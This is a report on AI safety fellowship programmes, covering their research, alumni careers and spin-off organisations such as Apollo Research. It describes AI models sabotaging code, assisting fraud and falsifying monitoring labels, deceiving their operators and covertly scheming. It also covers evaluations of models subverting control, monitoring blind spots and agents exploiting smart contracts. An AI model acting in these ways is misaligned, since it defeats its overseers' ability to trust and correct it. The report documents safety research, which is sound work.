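Anthropic researchers have since built on the experiment. In May 2026 they used agentic misalignment to test how well different kinds of safety training carry over to new situations. In July, a year after the original study, they published four case studies in which newer models from several developers still misbehaved, sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI.

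### The Hot Mess of AI

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) asked whether AI models fail by consistently and competently pursuing the wrong goal, as discussions of AI risk often assume, or by behaving erratically. Hägele and Gema, the first two of the five authors, were Anthropic fellows. The last author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a senior colleague at Anthropic, had argued in 2023 that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, so the fellows were testing an idea he already held.

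They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. The measure they cared about, error-incoherence, is the share of error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

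It runs from 0, where the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, where all of its mistakes are inconsistent.

Their coding experiment scores each software test as 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. If the model passes a given test with probability p, its expected error is 1 − p, which splits into a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Two models that each pass half of the tests on average can therefore differ in error-incoherence. If one always passes the same half and always fails the rest, its error-incoherence is 0. If the other has a 50% chance of passing each test, its error-incoherence is 0.5.

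The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on real software bugs, multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, and questions about AI safety. On all of these tasks, errors were more incoherent when the models had reasoned for longer or taken more actions.

Difficulty could explain that, since models think for longer about hard questions. To rule this out, the researchers split the model's attempts at each science question and each bug at the median length for that question or bug. In the paper's most convincing result, the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent.

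The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, but the trend was noisy.

For a cleaner test, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was

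f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where A is a matrix that makes the function curve upwards in every direction, so the lowest point is at b. Here the goal is known exactly, and so is every deviation from it. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. They learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there steadily.

Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the incoherence. With o4-mini, the variance of an average of E answers fell in proportion to 1/E, as statistical theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same. But an agent cannot average over attempts at actions it can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also helped slightly, except with Sonnet 4.

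Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence for this conclusion is much weaker than their evidence about reasoning length. They could calculate bias only on tasks with a known right answer, which are a poor way to find hidden goals. They acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing in training, the resulting bias should come to dominate as other errors shrink. Error-incoherence also measures only the share of total error that is random, so a system could fail mostly at random and still do its worst damage in the few cases where it fails on purpose. The models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, but anyone can repeat the measurements with the team's published code and data.

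### Tools and security work

Some of the fellows' most useful products are tools, so counting papers undervalues their work. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, with two mentors from Anthropic's interpretability team, released software that traces part of the computation a language model performs to produce an answer. Other researchers can use it to draw a graph of the steps, adjust the strength of a feature and see how the output changes. Fellows also worked on Petri, which uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. Anthropic has kept developing it, and the second version, from January 2026, added 70 scenarios and made it harder for models to detect that they were being tested.

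In security, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian studied whether AI agents could find exploitable flaws in smart contracts, the programs that hold and transfer money on blockchains. Their agents found vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million, along with two previously unknown flaws. Anthropic interprets this to mean that profitable attacks without human help are now technically possible. Attackers as well as defenders can learn from this kind of work which attacks are worth trying, so its net benefit depends on how quickly people fix their software.

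### What changes when a company runs the fellowship

Mentors at Anthropic pitch projects to the fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor, so every project is one that somebody at Anthropic wanted done. MATS fellows may also work on a project that an Anthropic researcher proposed, but they can choose a mentor at a non-profit or a rival company instead.

Anthropic also observes each fellow for four months before deciding whether to offer a job, and more than 35% of past fellows have joined the company. It tells applicants that strong performance may show they would fit in. This is a sensible way to hire, and probably better than an interview. But a fellow who wants a job has a reason to please the mentor, and perhaps to avoid a result that would embarrass the company.

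The published work gives little sign that this has happened. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), whose first author, Jifan Zhang, was a fellow, examined the written guidelines for how models should behave. The team generated more than 300,000 requests in which two values from such guidelines conflict, for models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. They found thousands of cases where the guidelines contradicted themselves or were open to more than one reading. A company that wanted only flattering research would be unlikely to publicise these findings or the blackmail results. Still, published papers cannot show which projects mentors never pitched or which results were never released.

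Fellows mostly work with open models and publicly available services rather than Anthropic's internal systems. This protects the company's secrets and lets outsiders repeat the experiments. But fellows also see less of how research inside the company works than employees do, which reduces an obvious advantage of training there.

### Fellowships that go beyond safety

USC Viterbi (2026) advertised five tracks to its engineering students in September: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that the programme was meant to "accelerate AI safety research", but more recent adverts describe its purpose as fostering "AI research and engineering talent".

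A fellow who speeds up training or finds a better way to train models through rewards may well help safety researchers, but the same work also helps Anthropic build more capable models, which is its main business. From 2026 onwards, the share of fellows who publish therefore differs from the share who publish safety research, and readers can know the second figure only if Anthropic reports the tracks separately.

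The line is hard to draw in the economics and policy track. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which Anthropic lists among the track's past projects, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. Fifty-two software developers, most of them junior, had to complete two tasks with a Python library none of them knew. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned some to use an AI assistant and had the others write the code themselves. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

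The group with AI scored 17% lower than the group without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports the gap as 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010) and says the AI users did not finish significantly faster. Scores also seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. According to InfoQ (2026), developers who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the developers chose how to use the assistant, and the keener learners may have been the ones who asked questions.

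This is labour economics, but it bears on safety because people who never learn to read code cannot supervise an AI that writes it. The finding is also awkward for research fellowships, because a fellow who gives most of the coding to an AI may finish a paper sooner but learn less about how to do the next one.

A newer Anthropic scheme is further from the original idea. In its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advert, from autumn 2026, the company invites philosophers, economists, lawyers and other experts to spend four months testing and improving how well Claude reasons in their fields. They will have access to internal evaluation tools and build training environments, and each will be paid $100,000 to $167,000. Anthropic asks for concrete results, but the advert does not mention papers. Some of these projects may make models wiser about difficult moral and political questions, which many people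 would count as alignment. But much of the output will probably be product improvements, and the public may never see it.

### Papers from smaller programmes

Two papers show that cheaper and less famous programmes can also produce influential work. One is *A is for Absorption* (2024) from LASR Labs, in which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a flaw in the sparse autoencoders that many MATS fellows had worked on.

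The team chose a simple subject, the first letter of a word, so that they would always know the right answer. They found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" and checked whether it was active on every such word. It was active on most of them but not on a few, such as "short", because a more specific feature for "short" had absorbed the information about its first letter.

This happens because the penalty on feature strengths is lower when the autoencoder represents "short" with one feature instead of two. Changing the autoencoder's size or the penalty did not solve the problem. Someone using a feature that appeared to mean "deception" to monitor a model could therefore miss cases without any warning. This helped explain why sparse autoencoders disappointed many people who had been enthusiastic about them in 2023.

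The other paper began at AI Safety Camp. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a simple video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The agent could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it had learned the wrong goal. Nothing in its training could have revealed this, because going right had always led to the coin.

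That made it one of the first clear demonstrations of a problem that alignment researchers had mostly discussed in theory. In the terms that Hägele and colleagues later used, the agent's failure was nearly all bias, the consistent kind of error that they expect to be less common in advanced systems. Lee Sharkey, one of its authors, was later a MATS mentor and the last author of the paper by Huben and colleagues on sparse autoencoders.

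Neither paper shows much about what a typical team at these programmes achieves. It is easier to find out which projects they offer. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and another fellowship, Pivotal, had advertised by December 2026, and sorts them by subject. A list of each project's results would be more useful for judging the programmes, but it would have to include the projects that produced nothing.

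## Where do fellows work afterwards?

The fellowships aim to bring people into AI safety as well as to produce papers, and most fellows who report their jobs have stayed in the field. MATS has reported that 75% to 80% of its alumni stay, and LASR Labs reports 90% for its own. These figures are probably somewhat high, because people who have left AI safety have little reason to answer a survey from their former fellowship. Some figures also count a few months of grant-funded research the same as a permanent job.

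### The 2024 alumni survey

The best-documented figures come from MATS's 2024 alumni survey. The 72 alumni who replied made up 46% of the first four cohorts and had finished the programme by summer 2023. Of these, 35 (49%) were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently. Together, the two groups made up 78% of those who replied.

The other 54% could change this result a great deal. If s is the share of them who were also in alignment, the share for all alumni is

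0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × s

The true share could range from 36%, if none of the fellows who didn't reply were in alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible. People who had left the field were probably less likely to reply, so the 78% among those who replied is more likely to be too high than too low. If those who didn't reply were in alignment at half the rate of those who did, the share would be 57%.

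The 78% also counts independent research as a placement, while the 49% counts only jobs and internships. Some independent researchers do excellent work, but many rely on short grants. One respondent had applied for safety jobs for years and now found short-term grants too stressful. Another was a postdoc working on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time.

Since the programme, 54% of respondents to the MATS survey had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. The other 46% of respondents includes people who never applied and people who failed early, so these figures are not a success rate for applicants. When asked what would help them now, 39% said job recommendations.

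Very few respondents said they worked on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). MATS first reported five people, or 7%, then found that two of them had not finished the programme in time to be part of the survey. Another two had replied in September 2024, after the cutoff for the analysis. That left one person, or 1.4%. MATS explained in its correction that adding the two late replies would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but that this would be misleading because other alumni who replied late would still be missing.

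Two of the three people worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a language model, and one of those two also worked on alignment. The third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which does not sound like capabilities work, so respondents did not all use the categories in the same way. Alumni who had moved to capabilities may also have been especially reluctant to tell MATS about it.

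### Five months after an extension

The available evidence on jobs after an extension, from one small group, is not very encouraging, even though fellows who stay for one ought to have better prospects. MATS followed up the 36 fellows whose extension ran from April to July 2024, and 18 answered about five months after it ended. Of those 18, eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) had no job. Depending on what the 18 who did not answer were doing, between 31% and 81% of all 36 were working full-time on safety.

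Six of those who answered were doing independent research, four were pursuing PhDs, one was building skills in industry and one had co-founded an organisation. The retrospective puts the share employed by existing organisations at 6% in its summary and about 17% in its main text. The 17% is probably right, because the groups add up to 18 if three people are in that category. The three may include one person who took a non-safety technical job at a frontier lab, a company that builds the most advanced AI models.

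Most of the fellows had wanted to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to and succeeded. In an earlier survey of 16 of them, at least 60% worried that they lacked the technical experience employers wanted, such as three to five years of software or machine-learning engineering. Between 30% and 50% mentioned visas or other geographical limits. Some good researchers may therefore have been out of work for reasons that had little to do with their research.

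MATS called the unemployment a partial failure of its support for people leaving the programme, and planned more career coaching and backup plans. But coaching cannot create jobs or make someone ready for the jobs that exist. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview from around the start of 2026, that safety organisations were growing fast and had money to hire. Anthropic's alignment science team, for example, was tripling in size each year. But new employees take up a manager's time, so these teams looked for people who could soon lead others. Kidd thought this was why many people with some retraining still could not find a job.

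The follow-up is two years old and the field has grown a lot since, so its results may not apply to fellows finishing in 2026.

### The 2025 alumni survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It had about 450 alumni and current fellows by then, so if it contacted all of them, the response rate was about 27%, down from 46% the year before. An unsigned MATS analysis from May 2026 summarises 106 of the replies, but only its totals are usable.

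Even the totals are inconsistent. In the analysis's main table, between 83% and 100% of respondents in each cohort worked at an AI safety organisation, or about 95% overall, but the text below the table gives the share as "50–80%+". The table also shows about 81% of respondents working at a frontier lab. That is far too high to fit the other evidence, probably because someone coded the answers wrongly, so it is best to ignore that column.

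Timing is also a problem because about a third of the 106 respondents belonged to the summer 2025 cohort, which was still running or had only just finished when MATS sent the survey. Some of them may have named MATS itself as their employer. The analysis describes the sample as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni and treats the results as an upper bound. The survey reasonably supports little more than the conclusion that alumni who keep in touch with MATS mostly stay in the field.

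### What the programmes advertise

Applicants are more likely to see the figures in the programmes' adverts, which are simpler and come with less explanation.

| Programme | Date | People covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Autumn 2025 | Alumni who finished before 2025 | 80% working on AI safety or security |
| MATS | January 2026 | "Alumni", with no cut-off date | About 80% working directly in AI safety or security |
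| MATS | Mid-2026 | Alumni who finished before 2025 | 80% working directly in AI safety or security |
| MATS | Late 2026 | Alumni who finished before 2026 | 75% working in AI alignment, transparency and security |
| LASR Labs | August 2026 | Alumni of previous cohorts | 90% have gone on to work in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Fellows in previous cohorts | 25–50% received a full-time offer |
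| Anthropic | Autumn 2026 | Fellows in past cohorts | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time |

MATS's 80% may be better evidence than either of its surveys. In 2024 MATS wrote that its survey data were incomplete and that it was looking up where each alumnus worked, since this was usually public. If the 80% comes from that research, it includes people who never reply to surveys, and the lowest estimates from the 2024 survey become very unlikely. But MATS does not explain in its autumn 2025 advert how it found people, how many it could not find or what it counts as safety work. It also says that more than 200 alumni work at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the research institute RAND and other organisations. About 270 people had finished MATS before 2025, and 80% of them would be roughly 215, so the 200 are probably mostly people already included in the 80%.

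The drop to 75% may reflect the inclusion of more recent alumni, who have had less time to find work. If the share of earlier alumni in the field stayed at 80%, about two-thirds of those who finished in 2025 would be in the field. MATS also changed the wording of the category, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

LASR Labs counts people who "have gone on to work" in the field, which could include some who have since left. It names employers including UK AISI, the safety organisation Apollo Research, the EU's AI Act office, OpenAI's dangerous-capabilities evaluations team and Coefficient Giving. Some alumni are doing safety research as part of a PhD. LASR's cohorts are small, so a few people can change the percentage noticeably.

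Anthropic's figures cover only the fellows it hires itself. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025), the company announced on 11 December 2025 that it had hired 40% of its first cohort full-time. Anthropic had planned for 10 to 15 fellows in that cohort, so 40% would be only four to six people. The later figure of over 35% is more useful because it covers several cohorts. It also suggests that Anthropic has kept hiring a similar share of fellows as the programme has grown.

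The share of Anthropic fellows who work in safety anywhere must be higher than 35%, because Anthropic says it has supported "many more" to work on safety full-time at other organisations. It does not say how many, so there is no Anthropic figure to compare with MATS's 80% or LASR's 90%.

### Moving from one fellowship to another

A hand-compiled dataset of LinkedIn profiles allows a rough comparison across nine programmes, including MATS, ERA, PIBBSS and the GovAI fellowship in AI governance. It covers 647 current and former fellows. About 80% of the alumni seemed to be working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits.

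This agrees well with MATS's own figure but only weakly confirms it. The 80% comes from a quick sort using AI tools and personal judgement, without a formal definition of safety work. The dataset also includes only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, an estimated third to a half of all alumni. It has 218 people from MATS, whereas MATS counted 446. People who have left AI safety may well drop the fellowship from their profiles. Some senior safety researchers may do the same to avoid messages from strangers, but there are probably fewer of them.

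The profiles are better evidence of how often people do more than one fellowship. Of the 647 fellows, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before, 72 did one afterwards, and some did both. MATS fellows were more likely to have done another fellowship before MATS (15.1%) than after it (6.9%). ERA fellows more often did another one after ERA (20.2%) than before it (9.5%), so ERA seems to serve partly as preparation for other programmes.

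About 10% of each MATS cohort has done MATS before. A second fellowship, at MATS or elsewhere, can be a sensible step, much as students do several internships before choosing a career, but it can also mean that the first one did not lead to a job. Repeat fellowships complicate the placement figures, because someone who has only started another fellowship may count as working in AI safety, and two programmes are more likely to count the same person.

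### Does a safety job at a frontier lab count as a success?

In all of these figures, a safety job at a frontier lab counts as a good outcome. Many people in AI safety disagree, because they consider the systems those labs are building dangerous. This disagreement greatly affects how to judge Anthropic's programme, since all the fellows in its 35% went to a frontier lab.

It is hard to tell how many MATS alumni work on safety teams at frontier labs. When a reader asked in 2024 for the share of alumni at these labs, MATS replied that those on the safety teams had generally ticked "alignment/control". The 49% who ticked that category therefore include both lab safety staff and people at non-profits. The adverts also combine the two groups. A rough estimate based on LinkedIn profiles is that about 30 people, or 4.5%, have frontier-lab jobs outside the safety teams, but it doesn't cover those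 on the safety teams.

The same dispute arose in the comments on the winter 2023–24 retrospective by Rocket and colleagues. Fellows had named Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as the organisations that interested them most. A policy researcher who posts as Akash thought most fellows could do more good in government, at independent evaluators or in new organisations. Akash said the labs were already popular and could pay for top technical talent, while governments struggled to compete. Akash also argued that MATS could not treat the fellows' preferences as given, because it had chosen both the mentors and the fellows.

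Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and admitted he was biased, defended the labs' alignment teams (but not their capabilities teams). He argued that whoever builds human-level AI should have excellent alignment researchers, and that some research is possible only with direct access to the newest models. He also thought that junior researchers would learn more engineering at the labs, and was sceptical of inexperienced people founding organisations.

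Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that interpretability researchers mostly do not need the newest models, because open models are now capable enough to study. He thought access to them mattered more for research on how weaker models can supervise stronger ones. He also saw a possible benefit in a company making a safer product that is nearly as good as its rivals', because governments could then point to it and require the rivals to do the same.

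But safety research can also help a company build and sell more powerful AI. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make models follow human intentions, but it also made chatbots useful enough to attract millions of users and heavy investment. Kidd was undecided whether this method had sped up AI development unnecessarily, and said "all safety work is capabilities work". Although his programme supplies the labs with staff, he also called the race between them "very reckless".

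Some also worry that people join the labs for money or status, or come to care less about safety once they are there. In the 2024 discussion, Kidd answered with mentors' ratings of how committed fellows were to reducing AI risks. The median fellow scored 8 out of 10, and 85% scored at least 6. A commenter objected that many of those mentors worked at the labs themselves.

Kidd found that mentors at labs gave an average rating of 7.3, while other mentors gave 8.0. Of the fellows who scored 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at a lab, compared with 27% of those who scored higher. Lab mentors may have been stricter, or the less committed fellows may have preferred to work with them. The commenter thought the second explanation much more likely. The ratings cannot settle the matter, because mentors gave them before the fellows had worked as lab employees. MATS recognised the danger and planned a workshop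 on safety culture at the labs.

The argument became much more public in autumn 2026. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who complained that AI companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to move fast, but did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about how seriously people there took the danger.

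A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged staff to leave. He argued that the labs' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the companies' main aim of releasing the next model. He accepted that there are real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that outsiders lack. Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safe AI, and he asks readers to join efforts like it. Nanda, Akash and Bengio all recommend something close to their own jobs, which is a reason to treat their advice with caution but does not make it wrong.

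They would probably all agree that many lab safety researchers do good research. It is harder to tell whether that research changes what the company does, and placement figures don't measure this. Lab safety jobs therefore belong in a separate category, so that readers can decide how to count them. The case for taking one is strongest when the work needs unreleased models or a say in how the company uses them, and much weaker when the research could be done just as well on open models.

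## Which organisations have alumni founded, and did the fellowship cause them?

MATS said in mid-2026 that its alumni had founded more than 30 organisations and other projects. The best known is Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deception. MATS also said that 10% of its alumni had co-founded active AI safety start-ups. It explained on an academic mailing list that this figure covers people who finished before 2025. There were about 270 of them, so about 27 were co-founders. MATS uses "start-up" loosely, since its examples include research groups as well as investor-backed companies.

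MATS names only some of these organisations, and for several it gives little more than the name.

| Organisation | Founder from MATS | Founded | Purpose | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn, winter 2022–23 | 2023 | Testing models for deception | Six staff are assessing models inside OpenAI |
| Timaeus | Jesse Hoogland, winter 2022–23 | 2023 | Studying how models develop during training | Hoogland is executive director |
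| Center for AI Policy | Thomas Larsen, summer 2022 and winter 2022–23 | 2023 | Advocacy | Larsen now works at the AI Futures Project |
| PRISM Eval | Quentin Feuillade-Montixi | By 2024 | Automated attacks that expose models' weaknesses | Feuillade-Montixi is founding another company, WeaveMind |
| Cadenza Labs | Not named | By 2024 | Alignment research | Not given |
| Theorem | Not named | 2025 | AI security | Has venture capital |

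MATS also credits its alumni with Simplex, Workshop Labs, Resolution and Leap Laboratories, which it calls a MATS spin-out.

Three of the four named founders were in the winter 2022–23 cohort, which had 58 fellows, and Hobbhahn and Hoogland had the same mentor, Evan Hubinger. That cohort may have been unusually good. But there were few AI safety organisations in early 2023, which left more obvious gaps to fill, and later cohorts have had less time to found anything.

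### Apollo Research

Hobbhahn already had a background in machine-learning research and had done independent alignment work when he joined MATS. According to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*, his cohort spent six weeks online and then two months together in Berkeley. In MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, he says this mattered because an organisation's founders need to know and trust each other, and it is hard to find people who share your research interests and whom you also like working with. He says MATS let future colleagues watch each other's research progress without committing to anything.

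*Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023) introduced a starting team of eight on 30 May 2023. The team thought starting with so many people would work well because many of them had worked together before. They had enough money to start but were $1.4 million short for the first year. The non-profit Rethink Priorities acted as their fiscal sponsor, which let them operate before they had set up their own legal entity. They had not decided whether Apollo should be a non-profit or a company with limits on its pursuit of profit. They could raise money by selling audits, but they worried about the incentives this would create.

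Open Philanthropy, already the main funder of MATS, supported Apollo in June 2023. It later recommended a further $2,178,700, according to its *Apollo Research General Support*.

Apollo's main concern was strategic deception, where a model seems to share its developers' aims but does not. For the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Apollo Research (2024) built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure deceived the people it was working for. In 2024 its staff showed that, in controlled settings, leading models could scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. The next year they worked with OpenAI to measure how well its training methods reduced scheming, as described in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026).

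AI companies now publish Apollo's results when they release new models. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists seven such models, from OpenAI's o1 to GPT-5.5 and from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. Apollo also builds a commercial product, Watcher, which monitors coding agents for companies.

On 16 November 2026, Apollo announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it:

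- Does training reward subversion?
- Can tests provoke it?
- Has it happened while OpenAI was using its models internally?
- Would the reasoning behind it be detectable?

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names three other assessors: METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Apollo's terms. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

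Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement but thought it fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Many safety researchers agreed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, also complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The pilot may therefore end without a clear answer to any of the four questions.

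Hobbhahn says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without MATS. An anonymous respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey made the same claim but left out "almost". Hobbhahn is well placed to judge whether he would have found the same colleagues elsewhere, and his explanation is specific and plausible. However, he is not a neutral witness, because he has been a MATS mentor and MATS uses his statement to attract applicants.

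Even if he is right, some of Apollo's work might have happened without MATS. Hobbhahn was doing alignment research before MATS, and his co-founders had strong backgrounds in it, so most of them would probably have worked on AI safety anyway. ARC Evals, now METR, was already testing models for dangerous capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues argued that a second team would be useful even if it did the same things, and they planned to concentrate on deception while ARC Evals covered a wider range of risks. Without MATS, there would probably have been less research on deception in 2023 and 2024, and other groups would have done some of it later. That makes the fellowship's effect smaller than Apollo's entire output, but still large for a single fellowship.

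### Timaeus

While at MATS, Hoogland became interested in how AI systems change during training. He then helped organise two conferences, one on singular learning theory and alignment and another on developmental interpretability. According to MATS, Timaeus's current research agenda came out of these conferences.

Most interpretability research examines a finished model. Developmental interpretability studies how the model got there, and it borrows its mathematics from singular learning theory. A neural network can usually represent the same function with many different settings of its parameters. The theory describes this with a number called the learning coefficient, λ, which is lower for simpler solutions that more settings can produce. For an idealised learner that has seen n examples, the cost of a solution is roughly

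F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's average error. The learner prefers whichever solution has the lowest F. When n is small, a simple solution can win even if it makes more errors. As n grows, nL grows faster than λ log n, so at some point the learner switches to a solution that is more complex and more accurate.

Researchers at Timaeus look for similar switches in real training, because a switch may mark when a model acquires a new ability. In early work, Hoogland and colleagues tracked an estimate of λ while they trained small language models, and found that training went through distinct stages. The models first learned which words tend to follow one another, then how to continue patterns from earlier in a text. If undesirable traits also appear in stages, developers might be able to catch them as they form. But real training differs from the idealised version, so the formula is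 only a guide to what to look for.

Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Timaeus, totalling $1,557,000, for its operating expenses.

The counterfactual claim for Timaeus is much more modest than the one for Apollo. In MATS's survey, a founder of Timaeus, presumably Hoogland, wrote that it was "very hard to say" what effect MATS had. The founder thought something like the agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but "we probably accelerated it by more than a year". It is not clear whether "we" means MATS or the founders. The answer also covers only the agenda, which an academic group could have pursued without anyone founding an organisation.

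If the answer is right, MATS should get credit for a head start of a year or so, not for everything Timaeus produces. A head start matters more when less time is left. If the research is useful only until someone builds very dangerous AI, one year is a fifth of the useful time when that happens five years after the work begins, and a thirtieth when it happens after thirty years.

The survey's other answers show that people find this kind of question hard. An alumnus who organised two conferences on singular learning theory ticked that they probably would not have happened without MATS, that MATS sped them up by less than six months, and that it sped them up by more than six months. These answers cannot all be true of the same conference, though they may refer to different ones. The founder of Cadenza Labs thought that probably no version of it would have existed without MATS. The founder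 of PRISM Eval ticked "possibly" for the same statement, and also reported that MATS made the result much better and sped it up by more than six months. MATS published only a selection of the answers, so it may have left out founders who thought the programme made little difference.

### When two programmes claim the same organisation

AI Safety Camp was another route to Apollo, besides Hobbhahn's. Two of Apollo's founders and several other staff had attended it. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the founding team, considered the camp pivotal in his move into alignment research. Lee Sharkey, also on the founding team, co-wrote the paper that began there, about a game-playing agent that learned the wrong goal. The camp's organisers also list a founder of Leap Laboratories among their alumni.

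Both programmes may be right that Apollo would not exist without them. That would be true if Apollo needed both Hobbhahn to meet his colleagues at MATS and Bushnaq to enter the field through AI Safety Camp. Adding up the organisations that each programme made possible would then count Apollo twice.

One solution is to divide the credit using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have arrived. Here, the first programme to arrive adds nothing and the second adds the whole organisation, so each gets half. But Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities may also have been necessary, in which case each of the four would get a quarter. A donor deciding whether to keep MATS open would still want to know what would be lost if it closed, which could be the whole of Apollo. But adding up the programmes' separate claims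 would overstate what they have achieved together.

Papers have the same problem. Apollo includes the work by Braun, Taylor and colleagues on training sparse autoencoders to preserve a model's output in its first-year summary, and MATS counts it among its own publications.

### Why a few founders matter so much

A founder can create jobs for other people, including other fellows. Apollo launched with a team of eight and now employs alumni of both MATS and LASR Labs. MATS also lists it among the organisations that supply mentors. A fellow who takes an existing job may only displace someone almost as good, but a founder may have no replacement. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* said the question for a founder is whether the organisation, and all the jobs it creates, would exist at all without them.

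This makes averages misleading. Imagine a programme with 100 fellows, of whom 97 each produce one unit of useful work and three found organisations that each produce 100 units. The three founders account for 76% of the 397-unit total. The average is almost four units per fellow, although 97 of the fellows produced only one. If the three organisations would have existed anyway, the programme's effect could be at most 97 units, even if it was essential to everyone else. Estimates of a programme's effect can therefore depend more on judgements about a few founders than on all the data on papers and jobs, which makes a reliable study hard to design.

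These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how unequal the real values are. Founders can also do harm on the same scale. The first commenter on the post pointed out that the central examples of founders in AI safety are arguably the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

### Should more fellows become founders?

*AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) argues that the field gives too much status to researchers and prolific writers, and too little to people who build organisations. Kidd, who helps run MATS, wrote the post with ChatGPT, described it as mostly "hot takes" and acknowledged his conflict of interest.

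Kidd's main argument is that the field needs new organisations to employ the growing number of people who want to work in it. Applications from would-be mentors were growing by a factor of 1.5 a year and applications from fellows faster still, while the number of researchers working in the field grew by a factor of only 1.25. (The EA Forum copy of his post gives 2.2 for mentors and 1.8 for fellows.) But he thinks the people most worried about AI tend to be cautious and theoretical, unlike typical founders, and that research jobs offer them better pay and higher status. Some funders have also deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations. He wants funders to ask explicitly for new organisations, and career advisers to treat founding one as seriously as other careers.

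Kidd also answers the objection that great founders succeed without help. He doubts he could have made the connections he needed to expand MATS without a workshop he attended in the winter of 2021–22. This is fair evidence that support can matter, though founders who got no help and gave up are unlikely to write about it.

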